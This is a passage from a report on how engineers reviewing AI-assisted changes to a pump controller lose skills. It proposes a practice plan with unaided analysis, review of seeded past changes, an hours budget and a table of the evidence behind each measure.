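| Spotting a wrong answer | Seeing that the sensor is an unlikely cause if the fault occurs only on cold mornings | Developers who had learned with AI scored lower on a quiz that included debugging |
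| Knowing the system | Predicting that a change to the display will affect the motor's protection | Students understood less of the code when an agent had written it |

None of these studies measured all three skills in the same people over time, so how fast each one fades has to be inferred. The ability to do the task is probably most at risk, because engineers can lose all practice at it when a tool does the task first.

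Engineers get some practice at spotting wrong answers, because the tool raises six false alarms a month. But this only trains them to reject items on the list. To notice a missing hazard, a reviewer has to search for it, and that skill will probably fade along with the ability to do the work. Experience also matters more for checking work than for suspecting problems. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports that people at all levels of experience were broadly aware that AI-written code might have problems, but that their ability to evaluate and debug it depended strongly on experience.

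Engineers' knowledge of a system can go out of date even if they forget nothing. At 200 changes a month, the controller gradually becomes a different program from the one they remember. Engineers keep up without extra effort if they write or carefully read the changes, but not if they only approve summaries.

Automation can also help people think about the whole system. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which having the autopilot on led pilots to plan in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were bad, but to plan more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they did not have to fly it by hand. The pump team could benefit in the same way if its engineers spend the hours the tool saves on test pumps and visits to customers.

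### A practice plan

Engineers already get practice on the 60 riskiest changes each month, because they save their own list of hazards before they see the tool's findings. They don't get it on work where the tool goes first. We assume that two of the eight engineers are trainees and that the team shares its work equally, including 100 fault reports a month. The plan has five parts.

1. **Trainees always analyse first.** This applies to fault reports and routine changes too. Afterwards, the trainee notes what each side missed and names the document or measurement that settles each disagreement. Once a week, trainee and experienced engineer discuss one case for half an hour.
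2. **Everyone else works unaided on one case in five.** The software picks the cases at random, because people would otherwise choose easy ones. The tool's findings still appear afterwards, so the customer loses no protection.
3. **Each engineer reviews one past change a month.** The change comes from the team's own history, and the engineer has not worked on it. Six of the eight contain a serious defect. A colleague plays the customer and answers questions, because some of the facts an engineer needs are in no record. The engineer learns the result at once.
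4. **Each engineer explains part of the controller every three months.** Without the tool, he traces one function from the sensor to the motor for a colleague, who asks what would happen if one part changed.
5. **The team tracks its unaided recall.** It counts how many of the defects in past changes its engineers find.

The weekly discussion also replaces conversations that no longer happen by themselves. Most respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues saw fewer opportunities for mentoring. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study based on junior developers' own accounts, 12 of 13 reports described beginners no longer asking colleagues questions about how to write something because AI answered them instead. Without those questions, an experienced colleague may not notice what a trainee doesn't understand.

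Past changes are better for teaching than live ones, which rarely contain serious defects. Of the 56 routine changes a month that engineers would analyse first under this plan, fewer than three would contain a serious defect even if these changes were as risky as the rest. Bainbridge also warned that a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies. A past change should therefore test whether the engineer asks the right questions rather than whether he recognises the empty inlet again.

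She also advised against making an automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in design changes does not have this drawback, but planting false flags in the tool's list does, so the team should plant few false flags.

The hours below include an assumed extra 30 minutes for each fault diagnosed without the tool's list. They include no extra time for reviewing a change unaided, because the team already allows 45 minutes for each review.

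| Part of the plan | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees diagnose faults unaided | 25 reports × 30 minutes | 12.5 |
| Others diagnose one fault in five unaided | 15 reports × 30 minutes | 7.5 |
| Weekly discussion | 2 trainees × 4 weeks × 30 minutes × 2 people | 8 |
| Past changes | 8 × 45 minutes | 6 |
| Explaining the controller | 8 engineers × 45 minutes × 2 people, every three months | 4 |
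| Keeping the scores | One person | 2 |
| Total | | 40 |

The 40 hours come to five per engineer, or about 3% of working time. The ten spare review hours cannot cover them, and planted errors and approval records already use most of those ten. Taking the 40 hours out of review when the team handles 400 changes would cut each review from 24 minutes to 18. On the earlier guesses about short reviews, engineers would then find about 9 of the 20 serious defects instead of 11. The hours should therefore come from the time agents save on writing code, and the manager's monthly record should show them separately.

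The scores can show that the team's recall has dropped, but they are too imprecise to rank individual engineers. Together, the engineers will review 72 defective past changes a year. If they find 43 (60%), the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 70%, clearly below the usual 80%. Each engineer will review only nine, and if she finds seven, the interval runs from 45% to 94%. Each engineer should see her own results, and managers should see only the total. The judgement of the experienced engineer who leads the discussions is also a better guide than the score to when a trainee can start seeing the tool's answer first.

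### Which parts have been tested

After the Polish study, experts called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. In 1983, Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The studies described here support some of these recommendations more strongly than others.

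| Measure | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees analyse first | Developers who worked without AI learned more in Shen and Tamkin's trial | Partly tested, but nobody in that trial saw the AI's answer after working alone |
| One case in five unaided | Doctors in both colonoscopy studies did about half their examinations without AI, with opposite results | Reasoned; the share of one in five is a convention |
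| Past changes with known results | Research cited by Bainbridge found simple pictures of a control panel adequate for training some kinds of fault detection, but not for unknown faults | Partly tested, in process control |
| Explaining the controller | Balepur and colleagues measured the loss of understanding, not a remedy | Reasoned |
| Tracking scores | The arithmetic shows what a score can detect | Reasoned; a score reveals a decline but does not prevent one |

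If the team cannot find all 40 hours, it should first cut the 7.5 hours in which experienced engineers diagnose faults unaided, because the evidence for them is mixed and the past changes would still reveal a large decline. It should cut the trainees' 20.5 hours last, because trainees who have always started from the tool's list may never have learned to work without it, whereas experienced engineers would be recovering a skill they once had.
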